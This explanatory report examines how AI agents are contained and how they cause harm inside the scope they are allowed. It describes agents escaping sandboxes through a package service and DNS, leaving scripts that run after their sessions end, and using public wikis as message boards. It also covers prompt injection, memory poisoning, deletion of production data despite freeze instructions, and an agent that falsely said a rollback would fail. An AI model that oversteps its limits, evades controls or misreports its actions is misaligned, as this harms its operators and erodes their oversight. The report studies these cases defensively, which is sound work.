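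According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, its frontier models now train without live internet access, inside low-permission sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. OpenAI no longer considers sandboxing sufficient by itself for highly capable models.

It has therefore added a way to stop a run from outside the sandbox. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, which must approve every request that a research job sends to a model. If a monitor orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room is down, no research job can use a model. This would have addressed the failed automatic stop in September. Control Room would not necessarily stop programs that an agent has already started. In July, some agents left scripts that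 sent information to the message board after the agents had finished.

The offline arrangement applies to training and most testing. When OpenAI's employees start using a model, they may give it access to the internet, the company's chat system and its code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, safeguards around it and live monitoring.

### A badly drawn boundary or an unavoidable path

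One explanation of the July incident is that OpenAI set the boundary badly. Agents that only needed to download packages could also write to the service using a shared credential, and the service could contact the whole internet. GitLab argues that existing controls still work if operators write allowlists more carefully. It recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. It also recommends blocking functions that an ordinary download never uses, limiting the service's outgoing connections to the registries it serves, and watching for unusual traffic.

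The other explanation is that a capable enough agent will find a path through any useful shared service. OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 6 July, but agents had found another way out by 8 July. OpenAI moved training offline, but a model got out through DNS. It reduced the remaining connections to a few supporting services, but its test agents found flaws in nearly all of those services.

The October tests are the strongest evidence for this view, but they also favoured the attackers. The agents had the infrastructure's source code, details of its configuration, notes on possible weaknesses and a very large computing budget. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. A flaw in a service therefore doesn't always give an agent a practical,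 unnoticed way out.

The two explanations also lead to different remedies. The table shows how four changes to a package service would probably affect each failure, judging from how the incident happened.

| Change | Messages between agents | Route to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch known flaws | No effect | Closes known routes until someone finds another |
| Give each run its own credential | Makes messages traceable, but blocks them only if runs cannot read each other's files | Little effect |
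| Let the service contact only listed registries | No effect on messages stored inside it | Reduces the route to those registries |
| Offer a fixed, read-only copy with no outside connection | Blocks them unless an agent takes over the service | Removes this route, even if an agent takes over the service |

Limiting the service to listed registries would have made the July attack much harder, because agents that took over Artifactory could not have used it to contact Hugging Face directly. They might still have used a listed registry as a relay or a drop point, since many registries let anyone publish. During the attack, agents stored stolen credentials and other files in someone else's account on an outside platform for software packages.

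The fixed copy is the only change in the table that does not depend on the service being free of flaws, but it lets agents install only what someone has chosen in advance. The evidence since July supports planning as if models that are good at finding new flaws can take over any service they can reach, and limiting what that service can contact.

OpenAI can do this for training because most training tasks don't need the live internet. The laptop agent's developer has less choice because the agent needs current libraries and has to push its fixes to a code host whose connections the developer can't control.

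## Harm done inside the allowed scope

An agent can do serious damage without escaping its sandbox. A network boundary checks where a request is going, and some also check its credential and the kind of operation. If the request passes these checks, it goes through, and any damage it does is in-scope harm. The laptop agent, for example, has to push code to the code host. A force-push, which replaces the history stored there, goes to the same server with the same credential and can erase a colleague's work.

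Uchibeke describes an agent with a limit of $100 per payment that sends a correctly formed request to charge $500. A sandbox that permits connections to the payment service lets the charge through, because its rules cover destinations and not amounts. A policy engine that checks the amount would refuse the charge, but neither control would stop a $90 charge to the wrong customer.

### The confused deputy

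*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The compiler, which turned users' code into runnable programs, had permission to write to its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. A program that uses its own authority in this way for a user who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

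Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's permission to write the user's output and Tymshare's permission to write statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given request. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the compiler could not determine which files were sensitive. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

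An agent that obeys a malicious bug report is like a confused deputy. The attacker cannot read the company's private repository, but the agent can, and the bug report gets the agent to use that access for the attacker. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will create huge numbers of confused deputies and recommends capabilities for managing them.

The comparison is weaker for what the deputy decides. Tymshare's compiler did a fixed job and the user could influence only where the output went, whereas an attacker's text can change the agent's whole job. To choose the right authority for each action, the agent would have to know whether the action came from the user's request or the attacker's text, but the model processes both in one prompt. Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate protection from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, the property that integrity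 labels on data are meant to preserve, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

Capabilities still help by leaving an agent less authority to misuse. But many agents have caused damage with no attacker involved, because they misjudged what the person they were rightly acting for wanted.

### Data destroyed with valid access

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the AI agent on Replit, an online platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

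The freeze apparently existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data, which customers rely on. Replit then automatically separated development databases from production ones, a change that would have limited the same mistake to test data. It later began keeping deleted databases for seven days (Replit, 2025). That helps when an agent deletes a whole database, but if the agent only empties the tables, the user still needs a rollback.

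#### The PocketOS deletion

The customer and the cloud provider have both published accounts of a similar case from 24 April 2026. The customer, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

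1. The agent met a credential error and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It sent Railway one deletion request. The token worked for the whole account, and the volume held production data.
4. Railway deleted the volume immediately, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

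The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the missing data.

The agent's instructions included rules that should have prevented this. One prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Its purpose clearly covers a request to a cloud provider, although its wording does not. Another rule prohibited guessing. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The model composed this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although Crane calls it a confession. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether anyone could undo the damage it had done.

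An egress allowlist would have helped only if it had excluded Railway, which PocketOS's own tools used. Keeping the token out of the agent's files or limiting it to staging would have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could limit a token to one project and environment, but concedes that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but the API the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

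#### Excessive permissions and ordinary accidents

The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate a system, causing a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder, Amazon blamed "user error" because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one region. Amazon has since required a second person to review production access. Both explanations can be true, since the outage may have required both a bad decision by the agent and permissions that allowed the agent to carry it out. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage in either case.

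An agent can do harm with access it needs for its task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and Claude accidentally deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox still had copies. Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, has a folder setting that allows reading and writing but not deleting. That setting would probably have prevented this accident, though an agent could still ruin a document by overwriting it.

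Nobody has reliable figures for how often such accidents happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* examined more than 7,200 public reports and identified 344 cases relevant to companies between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of these (55%), an agent did harm without an outside attacker. These figures may be skewed, because Cyera sells data-security software and dramatic failures are more likely to become public. The collection also doesn't include a count of tasks that went well, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

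### Text and code that others later trust

An agent can also do harm by writing something wrong or malicious in a place where it is allowed to write. The damage comes later, when a person or another agent relies on what it wrote.

An agent can contribute to harm even if it has no access to the affected system. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* mentions a breach at Meta, reported in March 2026, in which a software engineer followed an agent's advice without checking it. Limits on the agent's network would not have helped, because the agent supplied only text. Limiting what one engineer can change without a second person's review might have prevented the breach.

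Code can carry a mistake or an attack to many machines. In IBM's test of a GitHub assistant, for example, a developer could have accepted a fix for a fault that did not exist. NVIDIA warns that a malicious hook can affect everyone who copies the repository containing it. Its security team would therefore prevent agents from changing configuration files, even if the user approves. Developers cannot protect ordinary source code this way, because editing it is the agent's job. They have to catch harmful code in review, before anyone runs or merges it.

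According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, and the pages later needed cleaning up. Anyone may edit such a page, and changes may be published without review, so the wiki's access controls did not block the edits. OpenAI could have prevented this by blocking its agents from submitting changes to outside websites.

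#### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep text from one session to the next in a memory feature, an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`, a shared folder, or, if they run on a schedule, their working directory. An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the session ends, but one that gets into this stored text returns every time the agent starts. Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning and expects agents to need classifiers that check stored text at the start of a session. It describes the attack as a growing risk but does not report an incident.

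Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when agents regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind. Agents running at the same time can also pass bad text to each other. If a main agent trusts a helper agent's summary more than it would trust the original web page, an attacker who deceives the helper gains that extra trust.

Operators can reduce the danger by starting each session from a clean copy and requiring a person to approve changes to lasting instructions. If they record which session wrote each entry, they can remove everything a compromised session left behind. Starting from a clean copy also erases the useful things the agent had stored.

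### Working out the largest possible loss

When an agent needs permission to do something that can cause harm, an operator can still limit the total. Suppose a customer-service agent may issue up to 20 refunds an hour, each worth at most $50, and someone notices a problem and stops the agent after six hours. The largest possible loss in refunds is

20 × $50 × 6 = $6,000

The figure holds even if an attacker controls every decision the agent makes, as long as software outside the model enforces both limits. The table shows how each change, made on its own, would affect the figure.

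| Change | Largest loss in refunds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | 20 × $50 × 6 |
| Lower the cap to $20 per refund | $2,400 | 20 × $20 × 6 |
| Allow only 5 refunds an hour | $1,500 | 5 × $50 × 6 |
| Hold each refund for 4 hours, so that staff can cancel it | $2,000 | Only refunds from the first 2 hours have been paid |
| Stop at a total of $500 until a person renews the budget | $500 | The total no longer depends on time |
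| Give the agent a credential for one $40 order | $40 per credential | The agent cannot refund any other order |
| Give the agent read-only access | $0 | The agent can only recommend refunds |

The credential for a single order applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current job needs. It stops a dishonest customer from obtaining refunds on other people's orders. It limits total losses less tightly if the agent makes the same mistake with every customer. At 20 orders an hour and $40 an order, the loss could still reach $4,800 over six hours. Read-only access prevents the agent from issuing refunds, but the agent can still leak the customer records it reads.

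The bound also depends on how spending is counted. If ten copies of the agent run at once and each has its own counter, the bound rises to $60,000. If the counter resets at the start of every clock hour, a six-hour period that begins at half past overlaps seven clock hours, which allows $7,000. A cap on each payment does not limit the total unless the number of payments is also capped. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness in the Open Agent Passport, which checks each action separately and could approve many small transfers that add up to a forbidden amount. A draft of its next version keeps a running total.

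The time until someone notices is the hardest number to control. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agets* reports that AI agents entered the systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. None of the organisations detected this themselves, and the government learned of it from the AI developers. If the refund agent ran for a week before anyone noticed, the $6,000 bound would become $168,000. A fixed budget that only a person can renew limits the loss even if nobody notices, because the agent stops when the budget runs out.

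#### Operations that cannot be counted in dollars

Rate limits do little when a single operation can destroy everything. A limit of one deletion an hour would have made no difference to PocketOS. In such cases the best protection is a delay during which someone can reverse the action, and it must be longer than the time it takes to notice the action. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. A company that closes on Friday afternoon and reopens on Monday might not notice until the 48 hours had passed. The agent must also lack permission to cancel the delay or empty the trash.

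Another approach is to remove the harmful operation from the tool. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of Prisma, a database tool, that has no command for resetting a database. An agent with full database credentials could presumably still delete the data with another program, so this approach works best when the agent's credentials are also limited.

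### Approval by people and by classifiers

A person who approves each action could in principle stop one that every other rule permits, because a person can consider what the action is for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier data. These rates alone do not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

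To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work and approved or refused requests, without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

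Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a language model classifier replaces most approval requests. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions.

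#### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude Code allows tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, without consulting the classifier.
2. For most other actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's web page can persuade it directly.
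3. A quick first check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first check would block the action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

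The overeager actions are a better guide to in-scope harm than the commands in the study of testers, because they came from real work and often looked reasonable. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might treat this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

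Auto mode can also let harmful code through. Its classifier doesn't check edits inside the project because developers can review them later through version control. If nobody reviews them, a bad edit can reach other people unchecked.

#### What sandboxing does to approval

Claude Code's sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, which may help people stay attentive for longer, given how quickly the testers' performance declined. The sandbox makes harm outside its boundary less likely, but it also removes approval requests for commands inside the boundary. Those requests were a check, however weak, on in-scope harm. Without them, a sandboxed agent can delete the wrong folder in a project before anyone has a chance to refuse.

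People seem to pay more attention when they have a larger decision to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Users must have rejected some plans because they preferred a different design, not because they saw a danger, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans. Operators could therefore require approval only for plans and for the few irreversible operations. Crane proposes that a destructive operation should need a confirmation the agent cannot complete by itself, such as one by text message or email.

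### Actions that differ only in meaning

There is a strong argument that only the model's judgement, or a rule about what an action means, can prevent this kind of harm. Suppose the refund agent pays $40 to a customer whose parcel never arrived and $40 to another who falsely claims the same. Only the second refund is wrong, but both have the same destination, credential, operation and amount, so limits on those can't block one and allow the other.

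The same problem occurs in ordinary technical work. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the company's computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a job to be deleted, but this one may have been someone else's. A rule against all deletions would have prevented the agent from doing what the user asked.

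Operators can replace some judgements about whether an action is appropriate with rules. A refund policy described by Uchibeke requires a reason code from an approved list. But if the agent supplies the code, a customer who deceives the agent will also get an acceptable code. A stronger rule would check the refund against delivery or warehouse records that the agent cannot edit. For the laptop agent, the code host could refuse to delete any branch that someone else created. These rules can only check recorded facts, so anything unrecorded still requires judgement. Data labels can show that a request came from a stranger's text, but they cannot show that the agent misunderstood what the user wanted.

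An agent's judgement is also unreliable when its goal is good. Uchibeke cites a two-week exercise in which researchers gave six agents persistent memory and shell access. Some agents destroyed their own infrastructure to protect secrets, which can do more damage than a leak.

Better judgement reduces the expected loss much more than the worst case. If the refund agent issues all 120 of its permitted $50 refunds in six hours and 10% are wrong, the loss is $600. If a better model gets 1% of them wrong, the loss falls to $60. The largest possible loss is still $6,000, because an agent that misunderstands the refund policy could make the same mistake 120 times.
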